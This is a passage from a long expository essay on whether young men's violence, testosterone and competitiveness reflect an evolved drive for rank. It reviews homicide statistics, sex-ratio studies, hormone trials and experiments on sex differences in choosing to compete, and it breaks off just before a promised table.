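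A married man with 12 cattle can expect four children if he stays at home. If he joined a raid, he could expect only 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, even if success brought him a second wife and four more children. Selection would favour raiding in the first man and caution in the second.

In the example, the first man has no other way to get the cattle. If he were 20 and had an even chance of earning them by herding for someone else, he could expect two children without raiding and should stay at home. A 40-year-old bachelor without that option would have more to gain from raiding. But ageing bachelors aren't the most dangerous men, as they would be if poor prospects alone determined who was violent. Wilson and Daly found that killing still fell conspicuously with age among unmarried men in both Canada and Detroit.

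Their theory therefore needs a second premise, that competition for mates was fiercest among young adults for much of human evolution, so selection made men most willing to take risks at that age. This is plausible, since a reputation won at 20 can be useful for decades, but it can't be tested with homicide records.

### What is stable across countries

Men made up 81% of homicide victims and 90% of suspects worldwide in 2021, according to the United Nations Information Service in Vienna (UNIS Vienna, 2023). Their share of victims was about 80% in 2024, according to a later UN report cited by CBS News. *Homicide and Gender*, published by HEUNI, a UN-affiliated crime research institute, found that men accounted for an average of 95% of homicide convictions, with a similar pattern in every region.

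Men's share of homicide victims varies between countries. Small Arms Survey (2024) counted more male than female victims in 195 of 222 countries and territories, but women's share is larger where homicide is rare, and in some peaceful countries the numbers are nearly equal. HEUNI found that the rate of killings by partners and relatives is fairly stable across regions. Violent and peaceful societies therefore seem to differ mainly in how often men kill other men outside the family, the kind of killing Wilson and Daly's theory is about.

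Young men are often the most likely homicide victims too. In 2012, men aged 15 to 29 made up 35% of all victims and women of the same age 8%, according to the UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *Global Study on Homicide 2013*. *Surveillance for Violent Deaths* found that the male homicide rate in the United States in 2023 was highest at ages 20 to 24, at 23.4 deaths per 100,000. *A population-based study of homicide deaths in Ontario, Canada* also found the highest rate among men aged 15 to 29, about twice the rate for men aged 30 to 44.

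But this is not true everywhere. Farsang and Kocsor studied homicides in Hungary from 2011 to 2013 and in Australia from 2008 to 2010. The table gives yearly rates per 100,000 men of each age.

| Age | Offenders, Hungary | Victims, Hungary | Offenders, Australia | Victims, Australia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 5.8 | 2.3 |
| 25–34 | 4.7 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 2.5 |
| 35–59 (Hungary), 35–64 (Australia) | 2.8 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
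| Older | 0.8 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 1.1 |

The offenders fit the young male syndrome well, but the victims don't, especially in Hungary, where a man over 60 was almost four times as likely to die by homicide as a man aged 18 to 24. Farsang and Kocsor suspect that killers and victims were similar in Detroit partly because of American gun culture. Their figures also include men killed by wives, relatives and robbers, whereas the theory concerns fights between rivals. Robbery is an unlikely explanation in Australia, where money was the apparent motive in only 6% of cases, but family killings could account for some of the older victims. The Hungarian figures are therefore better evidence against the claim that victims are alike everywhere than against the claim that young men evolved a readiness to fight.

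### What a shared disposition can't explain

Homicide rates vary widely by region. UNIS Vienna reports 2021 rates of 15 per 100,000 people in the Americas and 2.2 in Europe. The UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* gives 0.9 as the latest figure for Eastern and South-Eastern Asia.

Homicide rates also differ greatly within countries. In the United States in 2023, men died by homicide at four times the rate of women, but Black men died at over 14 times the rate of White men. Black women (8.0 per 100,000) were more than twice as likely to be victims as White men (3.5). *The Fall and Rise of Racial Inequality in London Homicides* found that the gap between Black and White Londoners was far larger among males aged 16 to 24 than in the whole population. Circumstances seem to matter most at the age when the evolved appetite for risk is supposed to be strongest.

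A disposition that all men share can't explain differences of this size between groups of men. But it could make young men respond more strongly than other people to conditions such as poverty or a lack of police protection. Wilson and Daly similarly expected willingness to take risks to depend on circumstances as well as on age and sex. Weapons also affect how many fights end in death. Killers used guns in about 75% of homicides in the Americas in 2021 and 17% in Europe, so homicide rates probably exaggerate how much societies differ in men's willingness to fight.

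### Other explanations for the age pattern

In 1983 the criminologists Travis Hirschi and Michael Gottfredson claimed that the age pattern of crime was the same in all social and cultural conditions, and that no variable known to criminology could explain it. The first claim was too strong. Robbery and arson peak a little later than car theft and burglary, and white-collar crime peaks much later, presumably because employees have to be promoted before they can embezzle much. The pattern can also change quickly. O'Brien, Stockard and Isaacson (1999), in *The Enduring Effects of Cohort Characteristics on Age-Specific Homicide Rates, 1960–1995*, report that young Americans had become two to three times as likely to commit homicide as in the previous two decades, a change too fast for evolution to explain. Even so, crime generally rises in adolescence and declines during adulthood.

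Some sociologists replied that existing theories could explain this pattern, including labelling theory, which holds that treating people as criminals makes them offend more. Wilson and Daly objected that another sociologist had used labelling theory to predict that offending would keep rising with age. The objection is fair, but their own theory has a similar weakness. If willingness to take risks depends on circumstances, the theory is compatible with almost any level of violence, and only the pattern by age and sex is much of a test.

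The parts of the brain that support self-control are still maturing in the early twenties, which could help explain why men become less violent and take fewer risks as they get older. This explanation, like those based on hormones, describes how the behaviour works, so it is compatible with an evolutionary explanation of why men develop that way. But immature self-control doesn't by itself explain why young men are so much more violent than young women.

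Peer groups probably contribute too. Wilson and Daly found that killings by young men were more likely to involve several offenders than killings by older men. This fits the idea that friends lead one another into crime, but it also fits competition for status, because a fight does little for a man's reputation unless other people hear about it.

Poverty explains part of the pattern. In Detroit, unemployed men killed unrelated men much more often than employed men did at every age from 20 up, but not among teenagers. Unemployment was also highest among young adults, so it could account for some of the age curve. Wilson and Daly suggest that a shortage of resources, like a shortage of mates, can drive men to compete in more dangerous ways. Kanazawa and Still, in *Why Men Commit Crimes (and Why They Desist)*, extend Wilson and Daly's work on homicide into an evolutionary theory that also covers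 property crime. But a hungry man has reasons to steal that are unrelated to finding a mate, so the link with unemployment fits the resource account of the drive for power at least as well as the mating account.

### Does marriage make men less violent?

The link between marriage and homicide is more relevant to the mating account. In both Canada and Detroit, married men were less likely than unmarried men of the same age to kill an unrelated man, although in Detroit the difference was clear only after about age 25. Wilson and Daly's theory predicts this because a married man has less to gain from competing and more to lose. An alternative explanation is that violent men are less likely to marry.

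To separate the two explanations, Wilson and Daly looked at Canadian men whose marriages had ended. At every age, divorced and widowed men killed at about the same rates as single men, and much more often than married men. Divorced men may have been unusually violent to begin with, but that is less likely of widowers. The widowers' high rate is therefore the best evidence in their data that marriage itself restrains men, but it isn't strong. The numbers were small, and widowers may also have been poorer or more likely to drink than married men. Comparing the same men before and after their weddings would be more informative.

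Hirschi and Gottfredson doubted that relationships reduce offending, because delinquent boys are more likely than other boys to have girlfriends. Wilson and Daly replied that this pattern may hold only among teenagers. The pattern could also arise because taking risks attracts girls, which would support the mating account in a different way. Wilson and Daly had no data on whether becoming a father makes men less violent, and nobody had yet analysed age, marriage, work and fatherhood together.

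### Does a surplus of men raise violence?

If unmarried men are more violent because they are competing for wives, a shortage of women might make a society more violent. Part of the increase would come simply from having more men. If 90% of killers are men in a population with equal numbers of each sex, raising men's share of the population from 50% to 55% would raise the homicide rate by 8% even if nobody behaved differently. The more interesting possibility is that each man also becomes more violent.

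Schacht, Rauch and Mulder (2014), in *Too many men*, argue that neither theory nor evidence supports this expectation. A man who would struggle to find another mate has good reason to stay with the one he has, as Kokko and Jennions argued for animals. When women outnumber men, men have more to gain by looking for extra partners. In 15 small-scale societies, the opportunity for sexual selection among men fell from about 0.4 where there were three men for every four women to about 0.2 where there were five men for every four women. That trend is very uncertain, and the data also fit a flat or rising one.

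Schacht and colleagues reviewed 20 publications on violence and sex ratios. Nine linked a surplus of men to more violence and nine to less, while one had mixed results and one found no association. The results seem to vary with what each study compared. All six comparisons of homicide or violent crime between countries found less violence where men were more common, while all four studies within India or China found more. Three American studies found that women were more likely to suffer partner violence or homicide where men were in surplus.

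National sex ratios are a poor measure of competition for wives. *Adult sex ratios*, a 2022 review, notes that men outnumber women two or three to one in Qatar and Bahrain. Many of these men are migrant workers, whose marriage prospects may depend on the countries they came from. The six international comparisons also relied on similar data, so they are weaker evidence than six independent results.

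Later studies haven't settled the matter. Schacht, Tharp and Smith (2016), in *Marriage Markets and Male Mating Effort*, found more violence and crime in American counties where men were scarce. But prison removes men from violent places, so violence could be causing the shortage of men. Diamond-Smith and Rudolph (2018), in *The association between uneven sex ratios and violence*, found that in six Asian countries, the more men outnumbered women in a region and age group, the more likely those men were to report having raped a woman, been violent to a partner or used a weapon.

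The most informative test followed 758,498 people in the Stockholm area from 1990 to 2003. Filser, Barclay and colleagues (2021) found that municipalities with more men had lower overall rates of violent offending. But when they analysed individuals and adjusted for social and demographic differences, people in those municipalities were more likely to commit violent offences. The link held for men's violence against other men but not against women, and for childless men but not for fathers.

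That fits the mating account, but competition for women may not be the cause. In municipalities with more men, both men and women also committed non-violent offences at higher rates, so these places probably differed in other ways that encouraged crime. Further checks by Filser and colleagues also cast doubt on a causal link. The mating account doesn't clearly predict such a link, because a man who faces many rivals can respond by fighting them or by being a more devoted husband.

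## Does testosterone make people seek dominance?

Men aged 15 to 29 are unusually violent. They also have more testosterone, a sex hormone that the testes make in large amounts, than older men, and much more than women. If testosterone makes men seek rank, it is part of the proximate explanation of the drive for power, and it could also be a clue to how the drive evolved. The mating account would gain support if the hormone rose mainly when males had mates to win and then made them compete harder.

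In *Is testosterone linked to human aggression?* (2020), Geniole, Bird and colleagues recount a mid-19th-century experiment on chickens. The physiologist Arnold Berthold removed the testes of young males, which then failed to develop normal male aggression. When he transplanted a testis from another bird into them, they did develop it. Castration also reduces aggression in mice and macaques. In people, the link between testosterone and aggression is much weaker, and the main theory for why comes from research on wild birds.

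### The challenge hypothesis

In 1990 the biologist John Wingfield and his colleagues proposed the challenge hypothesis, which holds that a male bird's testosterone changes with his circumstances. At the start of the breeding season it rises to a moderate level, enough for him to make sperm and court. When another male challenges him, it surges towards the highest level his body can produce, and he becomes more aggressive. Once he has young to feed, it falls. According to *Harem-holding males do not rise to the challenge*, a study of wild geladas, high levels reduce fatherly care and survival, so a male does better if his testosterone can rise and fall quickly.

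Experiments in several birds support the hypothesis. Grebe, Sarafin and colleagues, in *Pair-bonding, fatherhood, and the role of testosterone* (2019), describe male sparrows that competed more and fed their young far less after being injected with testosterone. Sparrows given a drug that blocks the hormone's receptors did the opposite. But the effect on parenting may be limited to certain songbirds, and the evidence from mammals is less consistent than that from birds and fishes. Chimpanzees fit the hypothesis quite well, though. Geniole and Carré (2018) report that males have more testosterone and compete more when a female who has already given birth is ovulating, but not when the ovulating female has never given birth.

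Archer, in *Testosterone and human aggression* (2006), extended the challenge hypothesis to people. He contrasted it with what he called the mouse model, in which testosterone makes males more aggressive from puberty onwards. The challenge hypothesis predicts that the rise in testosterone at puberty doesn't increase aggression by itself. It also predicts that sexual arousal and contests with other young men raise testosterone further, that these surges make men more aggressive, and that fathers who care for their children have less testosterone. Archer concluded that most of the predictions had support, although few of the studies were designed to test them. He found little evidence that surges increase aggression, which he considered the central claim of the hypothesis.

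The sociologist Allan Mazur had proposed a similar theory about rank rather than mating. *Androgen modulation of social decision-making mechanisms in the brain* describes his biosocial model, in which testosterone promotes status seeking and a person's new rank then affects their testosterone. Winners should end up with more testosterone and losers with less.

### Levels, surges and doses

Testosterone could affect the desire for rank at different times of life. Before birth or soon afterwards, it influences how the brain develops, which biologists call an organising effect. Archer describes this as priming the brain rather than changing behaviour directly. Researchers cannot ethically give testosterone to human fetuses, so many have used the relative lengths of the index and ring fingers to estimate exposure before birth, though others now seriously doubt that finger lengths reflect it.

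In adults, researchers often compare baseline testosterone, a person's level at rest, with how aggressive or competitive that person is. A correlation between the two doesn't show which causes the other, because competing can raise testosterone. Measuring how much testosterone changes during a contest tests the challenge hypothesis more directly, but a man who takes the contest more seriously might have a larger rise and also become more aggressive, even if the rise doesn't cause the aggression.

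Experiments that randomly assign people to receive testosterone or a placebo avoid these problems. However, most use a single dose and test people within a day, so they provide little information about the effects of years of high testosterone.

### Testosterone and aggression

Geniole and colleagues combined human studies of all three adult measures. Baseline testosterone correlated with aggression at only 0.054, based on 116 estimates from about 15,000 people. The table shows men's and women's results separately, with 95% margins of error in brackets.

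| Measure of testosterone | Correlation with aggression, men | Correlation with aggression, women |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline level | 0.071 (0.041 to 0.101) | 0.002 (−0.041 to 0.044) |
| Short-term change | 0.162 (0.076 to 0.246) | 0.010 (−0.090 to 0.109) |
| Given dose | 0.055 (−0.013 to 0.122) | 0.012 (−0.140 to 0.163) |

Among men, baseline testosterone was associated with about 0.5% of the variation in aggression, and short-term change in testosterone with about 2.6%. The true figures may be somewhat higher, because a single saliva sample is a rough measure of testosterone. But studies that found no association may have gone unpublished, and correcting for this lowered the correlation for men's short-term changes to between 0.12 and 0.15. The difference between the baseline and short-term associations was not statistically significant, so there is only modest support for the claim that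 surges matter more than baseline levels.

The baseline correlation was much higher in samples that included criminal offenders (0.173) than in other samples (0.032). Offenders may differ more from one another in aggression, which would make a relationship easier to detect. Prison may also involve more contests over rank, which could raise the testosterone of the men who fight in them.

The average effect of testosterone doses was not significantly different from zero, but this result came from only 13 estimates and about 1,000 people. The margin of error for men runs from slightly below zero to 0.122, so the experiments are compatible both with no effect and with the whole baseline correlation being causal. Geniole and colleagues calculate that a study would need about 600 men to have an 80% chance of detecting a baseline correlation of 0.1, but the average study of baseline testosterone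 had 117 participants.

Aggression is also an imperfect measure of the desire for rank, because people can pursue rank through skill or generosity and can lash out without any interest in rank.

### Doses when rank is at stake

Some experiments have tested the desire for rank more directly. In *Exogenous testosterone increases status-seeking motivation in men with unstable low social status* (2019), 173 men competed repeatedly on a task that required real effort, and the researchers gave them a high or low rank that was either stable or open to change. In the first part, testosterone made men compete harder only if their rank was low and unstable. The second part compared stable and unstable hierarchies directly:

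| Rank | Effect of testosterone on motivation to compete |
|---|---|
| Low and unstable | Higher |
| Low and stable | Lower |
| High and stable | Higher |

Testosterone increased competitive effort among low-ranking men who could still rise and reduced it among those who couldn't, as one would expect if it affects the pursuit of rank rather than aggression in general. It also increased effort among men whose high rank was already secure, which is harder to explain this way.

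The sample was small for such a detailed pattern. An equal split by treatment and by high or low rank would have put about 43 men in each group. The researchers also reported that personality and two genes altered the effects, which requires dividing the men further. The result needs repeating with many more men.

*Exogenous testosterone increases the audience effect in healthy males* describes another experiment, in which 140 men decided whether to accept a personal cost so that a charity would receive money. They were more generous when someone was watching, and testosterone increased this difference. A man who wants a good reputation has reason to give more in public, so the researchers interpreted the result as status seeking. If they are right, testosterone can promote kindness as well as aggression, depending on which earns respect.

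Testosterone doesn't seem to change how men judge other men's rank. Ye, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *How testosterone administration affects social rank perceptions*, showed 110 men photographs of other men in dominant, prestigious, smiling or neutral poses. Participants given testosterone rated dominance and prestige about the same as those given a placebo. The experiment could reliably detect only medium-sized or larger effects, and a man can judge others' rank accurately whether or not he wants high rank himself.

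### The larger trials

Larger experiments have mostly found no effect on competitiveness. Nadler, Wibral and colleagues (2024), in *Does a single dose of testosterone increase willingness to compete*, report two such experiments, designed by separate teams in Europe and the United States. Dolan (2025), in *Testosterone doesn’t do what you think it does*, describes them in more detail. In Germany, 91 men completed a series of tasks about a day after receiving testosterone or placebo gel, and in California 242 men completed similar tasks over the course of a day. In one task, each man chose between being paid for his own performance and entering a tournament against another participant. Testosterone had no significant effect on how often men chose to compete, how confident they were or how much risk they took.

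In the largest trial, reported in *Investigating the effects of single-dose intranasal testosterone on economic preferences*, Dreber, Johannesson and colleagues (2025) gave 1,000 men a nasal gel containing either 11 milligrams of testosterone or none. Earlier work had found that this dose raised testosterone in the blood by 60 to 80%. Half an hour later, the men began tasks in which they shared money, trusted strangers, took risks and chose whether to compete in a tournament. The researchers had published nine predictions before looking at the data, and none held. Men who had received testosterone chose the tournament 1.9 percentage points more often than men who had not, with a margin of error from 4.1 points less often to 7.9 points more often.

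Some earlier experiments had found that testosterone affected only men with dominant personalities, but in this trial it did not increase such men's willingness to compete any more than other participants'. The null result is more convincing because two of the researchers, Geniole and Carré, had previously reported that a dose of testosterone makes some men more aggressive.

Testosterone might also lead men to compete by making them overconfident. *Does Testosterone Affect Cognitive Reflection?* (Knight, Nave and colleagues, 2026), by many of the same researchers, tested this in 1,000 men. The men worked on problems that have a tempting wrong answer and then rated their confidence. Testosterone had no significant effect on their scores, and it made them less confident, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

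Longer treatment hasn't produced clear effects either. In a 2024 trial by Lieberman and colleagues, young men on a severely restricted diet received 200 milligrams of testosterone or a placebo weekly for 28 days. Testosterone had no consistent effect on aggression, competition or risk taking. The diet may have blunted its effects, so this result is weaker evidence than it would be in well-fed men.

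A defender of the challenge hypothesis could reply that the men in Dreber and colleagues' trial sat at isolated computers and had no rank to lose. This is reasonable, since the experiments that found an effect on status seeking involved a visible rank or an audience. But those experiments were also much smaller, and small experiments produce more false positives. A large trial in which men can gain or lose rank in front of others would show which explanation is right.

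### Risk taking

The evidence on risk is more divided. Sánchez Rodríguez, Bailo and colleagues (2026), in *No relationship between testosterone and risk aversion*, combined 52 studies and found a correlation of −0.002. More than half of their 94 estimates used finger lengths, which are a poor guide to an adult's hormone levels, but excluding them hardly changed the result. Only choices between lotteries showed a positive relationship, with a correlation of 0.09.

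Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Unpacking the Link Between Hormonal Fluctuations and Risk-Taking*, found that testosterone did increase risk taking, by 0.22 standard deviations (a correlation of about 0.11). They combined 98 studies and included measures of impulsivity and sensation seeking. Neither analysis included the trial by Dreber and colleagues, whose results imply an increase of about 0.08 standard deviations. That is not significantly different from zero, but by the strict standard the researchers used, the trial can't rule out an effect as large as Yuan and colleagues' average.

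Even if Yuan and colleagues are right, the effect may not be specific to testosterone. They found almost the same effect, 0.20, for estradiol, a hormone usually associated with women.

### Does cortisol change the effect?

One explanation for the inconsistent results, known as the dual-hormone hypothesis, is that testosterone makes people seek dominance only when cortisol is low. The body releases the hormone cortisol under stress, and researchers have linked it to avoiding other people. A frightened man would plausibly avoid a contest he would otherwise enter. *Testosterone and cortisol jointly regulate dominance* (2010) reported that people with more testosterone were more dominant as leaders and in competition, but only if they had low cortisol.

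*A meta-analytical evaluation of the dual-hormone hypothesis* (Dekkers, Agelink and colleagues, 2019) combined 33 studies with 8,538 participants. The interaction between testosterone and cortisol was in the predicted direction, but the effect size was only −0.061, and there were signs that publication bias and flexible analysis had inflated the results. Dreber and colleagues found no interaction in the predicted direction for either the men's own testosterone or the dose they were given.

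The hypothesis has probably replicated so unevenly partly because most of the studies were small. Showing that cortisol changes the effect of testosterone takes many more people than showing that testosterone has an effect. Researchers can also choose among many outcomes, from leadership to psychopathy, and among ways of measuring the hormones. For example, *No Evidence for a Relationship Between Hair Testosterone Concentrations and 2D:4D Ratio* found no link between testosterone and risk taking overall, but did find an interaction with cortisol in a small sample of men. Some studies have found the reverse pattern, with testosterone linked to aggression or cheating when cortisol was high. The original idea may still be right in some settings. *The interaction between cortisol and testosterone predicts leadership* reports that the two hormones jointly predict which rock hyraxes lead their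 groups. But in people the effect is too small and too unreliable to support the claim that testosterone drives dominance.

### Partners and children

The evidence that men's testosterone depends on their family circumstances is stronger. Grebe and colleagues combined 114 estimates from 66 studies and found that single men had more testosterone than men in relationships (a correlation of 0.149), and childless men had more than fathers (0.189). After adjusting for publication bias in various ways, they put the likely ranges at 0.08 to 0.15 for relationships and 0.15 to 0.19 for fatherhood. Testosterone differs between fathers and childless men about as much as it does between men aged 20 and men aged 32.

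Most of the studies compared different men at one time, so they can't rule out that men with less testosterone are more likely to start families. But the few studies that followed the same men support the view that becoming a father lowers testosterone.

Lower testosterone in men who are in relationships could help explain why married men are less likely to kill, but probably not by much. If being in a relationship correlates at 0.149 with lower testosterone, and testosterone correlates at 0.071 with aggression, the path through testosterone accounts for a correlation of only about 0.01 between being in a relationship and lower aggression. The same problem applies to any claim that marriage rules make men less aggressive by lowering their testosterone.

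### Mating or rank?

The drop in testosterone among partners and fathers and the rise with sexual arousal that Archer described both fit the idea that the hormone serves competition for mates. Some studies also reported that a few minutes of conversation with a woman raised single men's testosterone, but *Hormonal responses to brief social interactions* found no significant rise after a brief conversation with someone of the opposite sex.

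Other findings suggest that testosterone's role extends beyond competition for mates. Men's testosterone responds to sports and laboratory games in which no woman is at stake, and Grebe and colleagues cite research linking higher testosterone to protecting an infant. A father defending his child needs to be ready to fight, even though he isn't trying to win a mate.

None of this rules out an origin in competition for mates. If high rank brought ancestral men more mates, selection could have linked testosterone to contests over rank in general, including those with no women nearby. The resource account predicts the same link wherever rank brought food or safety. A testosterone surge during a judo match is therefore compatible with both accounts.

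Evidence from women is more informative, because any desire they have for rank doesn't seem to depend much on testosterone. Their aggression was not related to their baseline testosterone or to short-term changes in it, although saliva tests are less reliable at women's low levels. Female black coucals also fight hard for mates without male levels of the hormone.

In adult men, testosterone probably affects readiness to compete slightly, perhaps mainly when rank is in doubt. It is unlikely to create the desire for rank, since a large temporary increase barely changes men's willingness to compete. Exposure before birth or at puberty could still have shaped that desire, and experiments that give testosterone to adults can't show whether it did. One study found no link between testosterone in umbilical cord blood and economic preferences later in life, but those preferences are a poor measure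 of the desire for rank.

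## How much do women and men differ in competitiveness and dominance?

If competition for mates gave men a stronger drive for rank, men should compete more than women when researchers offer both the same chance. Psychologists usually express such differences in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people vary around the average, but they are easier to understand as the chance that a randomly chosen man outscores a randomly chosen woman. That chance is 50% if there is no difference. If men average half a standard deviation higher, it is about 64%, so the woman scores higher in more than a third of pairs.

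The same difference looks larger among extreme scorers. If scores follow a bell curve, about 6.7% of men and 2.3% of women score more than two standard deviations above the female average. People who fight their way to the top of a government or a gang are probably unusual, so a modest average difference could matter a lot among them. However, real scores often depart from a bell curve at the extremes.

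### Piece rate or tournament?

Most of the evidence on competitiveness comes from one experimental design. Niederle and Vesterlund (2007), in *Do Women Shy Away from Competition?*, put 80 people at the University of Pittsburgh into groups of two men and two women. Everyone spent five minutes adding up sets of five two-digit numbers at a piece rate of 50 cents per correct answer. They then did it again as a tournament, in which the best in each group earned $2 per correct answer and the others earned nothing. Before a third round, each person chose between the piece rate and the tournament. Those who chose the tournament had to beat the rest of their group's second-round scores.

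Men and women were about equally good at the task. In the tournament round, men averaged 12.1 correct answers and women 11.8, and women won 11 of the 20 tournaments. But 73% of the men and only 35% of the women chose the tournament for the third round. If pairs who made the same choice count as half a win, this is equivalent to a 69% chance that a random man is more competitive than a random woman.

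Both women and men made choices that lowered their expected earnings. People who had solved at least 14 problems could expect to earn more by competing, but eight of the 12 women and three of the 12 men in this group chose not to. Among those who had solved 12 or fewer, who could expect to lose money by competing, 14 of the 22 men and nine of the 24 women competed.

### Taste, confidence and risk

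A man might choose the tournament because he enjoys competing, because he overrates himself or because he doesn't mind risk. Niederle and Vesterlund tried to separate these reasons. They asked people to guess their rank in the group, and 75% of men and 43% of women thought they had come first. They also let people enter their old piece-rate score in a tournament, which involved the same kind of gamble without any further competing. Comparing men and women with similar guesses reduced the gap in tournament entry from 38 percentage points to 28. Also accounting for whether people entered their old score reduced it to 16, and Niederle and Vesterlund attributed this remaining gap to a difference in taste for competition.

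Critics think the original analysis subtracted too little of the effect of confidence and risk attitudes from the gap in willingness to compete. Suppose a man is 90% sure that he came first and a woman is 40% sure. Both will guess "first", so the analysis treats them as equally confident and wrongly counts the effect of his extra confidence as a taste for competition. Buser (2026), in *Gender differences in willingness to compete*, describes a larger study by Gillen, Snowberg and Yariv in which better measures of confidence and risk reduced the remaining gap to zero. Van Veldhuizen removed the competition from the choice but kept the same odds, and found almost the same gap. Lozano and Reuben found that most people do consistently like or dislike competing, but that men and women don't differ in this.

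Gaviria and Espin found contrary evidence in a 2025 project of eight studies with 1,833 people in seven countries. Participants judged emotions from photographs of eyes. The researchers matched each person with an opponent who had scored exactly the same, so confidence should have mattered much less, and they made competing less risky. Women still chose to compete less often, by 6 to 7%, with no sign that the gap differed between countries. A sex difference in taste for competition therefore probably exists, but it is small, and most of the gap in the original experiment seems to come from confidence and attitudes to risk.

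This distinction matters more to economists than to the mating account. If selection made men compete more, it could have done so by making them overconfident or tolerant of risk.

A bigger problem is that choosing a tournament isn't the same as seeking dominance. The winner gets money, but no authority over the losers or deference from them. According to Buser, the choice reflects enjoying competition, needing to win and liking challenges of any kind. The need to win is probably closest to dominance, since people who have it tend to be more narcissistic and manipulative, whereas people who enjoy competing tend to be more outgoing. An experiment by Brandts, Gërxhani and Schram comes closer to testing the desire for rank, because nothing was at stake except people's place in a ranking. It suggested that men and women may differ in how much they dislike being ranked.

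### The average gap and what changes it

The original gap was unusually large. Markowsky and Beblo (2022), in *When do we observe a gender gap in competition entry?*, combined 409 estimates from 110 studies and found that men chose the tournament 13 percentage points more often than women. On the scale used earlier, that is a 56 or 57% chance that a randomly chosen man is more competitive than a randomly chosen woman. The gap was almost the same in a representative Dutch sample, where 34% of working-age men and 22% of working-age women chose to compete.

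Markowsky and Beblo found the largest gaps among students doing mathematical tasks in laboratories, and almost none in verbal tasks or in settings closer to everyday life. *Competing Against Stereotypes* (Hild and Hilweg-Waldeck, 2026) compared 30 tasks from 127 papers. Men entered competitions more often in most of the tasks, especially forecasting share prices and throwing balls into buckets. Women entered more often when the task was recognising emotions or remembering pictures. Differences in men's and women's performance explained only 1.7% of the variation in the gap.

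Beliefs about performance explained much more, about half of the variation. Hild and Hilweg-Waldeck asked 749 Americans to guess how well men and women had done at 23 of the tasks, and the gap in entry tended to be larger on tasks where people imagined a larger male advantage. When the researchers called a card game a "Memory task", 44% of players thought women were better at it, compared with 31% when they called it a "Math task", but the label had no detectable effect on who competed. The shift in beliefs may have been too small to affect entry, or something else may cause both the beliefs and the gap. The figures for particular tasks are also uncertain, because 19 of the 30 tasks appear in only one paper each.

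The sex difference in willingness to compete also depends on the opponent. *No Gender Difference In Willingness to Compete When Competing Against Self* reports two experiments with 1,200 people, in which men were more willing than women to compete against others but no more willing to compete against their own past scores. Buser cites an experiment in which women competed as often as men when all their opponents were women.

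There is less evidence on competition for high stakes. On a Dutch game show with very large prizes, women were much more likely than men to take a small sure payment instead of competing, but only when most of their rivals were men. The purpose of the prize may also matter, since women are more willing to compete when the winnings go to their children. Experiments that offer participants small cash prizes for themselves could therefore understate how hard women compete for other things.

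### The Maasai and the Khasi

Gneezy, Leonard and List (2008, *Gender Differences in Competition*) ran a simpler version of the experiment in two very different societies. The Maasai of Tanzania are patriarchal. Men often have several wives, and most women need an older man's permission to travel far if their husband is away. Among the Khasi of north-eastern India, property passes to the youngest daughter, and a husband who joins his wife's household has no authority in it.

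Each person had ten attempts to throw a tennis ball into a bucket three metres away. Beforehand, they chose between a fixed payment for each success and three times as much if they beat an unseen opponent. The fixed payment was roughly a day's wage.

| Society | Men who chose to compete | Women who chose to compete |
|---|---|---|
| Maasai | 50% of 40 | 26% of 34 |
| Khasi | 39% of 28 | 54% of 52 |

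Men and women were about equally good at the task in both societies. Men and women also took similar risks in a separate gambling experiment, so caution among Maasai women is an unlikely explanation.

Harvard Kennedy School's summary of the study, *Gender Differences In Competition*, overstates the finding when it says the usual result "reverses in matrilineal societies" (those that trace descent through women). The study included so few Khasi men that the margin of error runs from women competing about 8 percentage points less often than men to 37 points more often. The reversal was not statistically significant in the raw data and only marginally so (p < 0.07) after adjusting for age, income and other differences. The evidence that the sex difference varied between the two societies is stronger.

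The Khasi result is more striking in one respect because the task was throwing balls into buckets. The Americans in Hild and Hilweg-Waldeck's survey thought that men had scored 25% higher than women at this, a larger male advantage than they expected for any other task. The Khasi may not share that stereotype, but Western researchers would be unlikely to choose this task to favour women.

Khasi men, however, hold political office and serve as priests, and people chastise women who speak up on public affairs, so Khasi society is not the reverse of Maasai society. Khasi women's willingness to compete for money has evidently not brought them political power.

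### Other societies and children

Klonner, Pal and Schwieren (2020), in *Equality of the Sexes and Gender Differences in Competition*, later studied the same part of India. They coded the customs of 26 communities and found only one, the Dimasa, in which men and women had similarly important rights. They repeated the ball-throwing experiment among the Dimasa, the Khasi and the patriarchal Karbi. Karbi men competed almost twice as often as Karbi women. Dimasa men competed 18% more often than Dimasa women, not a significant difference, and Khasi women competed 13% more often than Khasi men. Chowdhury and Peter (2026), in *Experiments on Gender and Competition in the Field*, note that the Khasi difference was again not significant. Khasi women competed more often than Khasi men in both studies, but the evidence for a society where women compete more than men still comes largely from this one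 people.

Tracing descent through mothers doesn't seem to be enough to remove the gap between women and men. Lowes studied 27 ethnic groups in Central Africa and found gaps of similar size whether people traced descent through mothers or fathers. But in the groups that traced it through mothers, couples rarely lived with the wife's family, and men kept much of the control over resources.

Among the Nandi of Kenya, some women become "female husbands" and take on a man's social role so that property can be inherited. Palacios-Huerta found that men competed twice as often as ordinary women, and that female husbands competed as often as men. Chowdhury and Peter consider this remarkably clean evidence for the influence of social norms. It is persuasive unless the women who became female husbands were already unusually competitive.

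Elsewhere the results vary. Researchers found no sex difference in competitiveness among energy entrepreneurs in Rwanda or students in the United Arab Emirates. In Uganda they found a difference in the countryside but not in towns. One study in China found no difference, while another found that men competed more than twice as often as women. Among the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, women competed less than men at skipping and at a test of strength, but not clearly less at collecting beads.

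Some of this variation is probably noise. If about 40% of people choose to compete, a study needs roughly 220 men and 220 women to have an 80% chance of detecting a 13-percentage-point gap. Many field experiments are much smaller, so a study of a single village could find "no significant difference" even if the true gap there matched the worldwide average.

Results from large surveys are more uniform. Buser, Cappelen and colleagues analysed answers collected in 2022 from more than 66,000 people in 62 countries. Men described themselves as more willing to compete than women did in all but two countries. These self-descriptions may partly reflect how people think a man or woman ought to answer, but they make it unlikely that the difference is limited to Western students.

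Studies of children have produced conflicting results on when the gap in competitiveness begins. In Austria, boys chose to compete more often than girls as early as kindergarten, whereas German preschool boys and girls did not differ in a running task. Among Khasi and Karbi children aged 7 to 15, there was no gap before puberty, and around puberty only the Karbi girls became less competitive. In Colombia, boys and girls aged 9 to 12 were equally competitive at running, skipping, mathematics and word searches.

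### Aggression, assertiveness and the desire to lead

Dominance is harder to measure than willingness to enter a tournament, so researchers measure related traits instead. The table gives approximate differences, and positive numbers mean men score higher.

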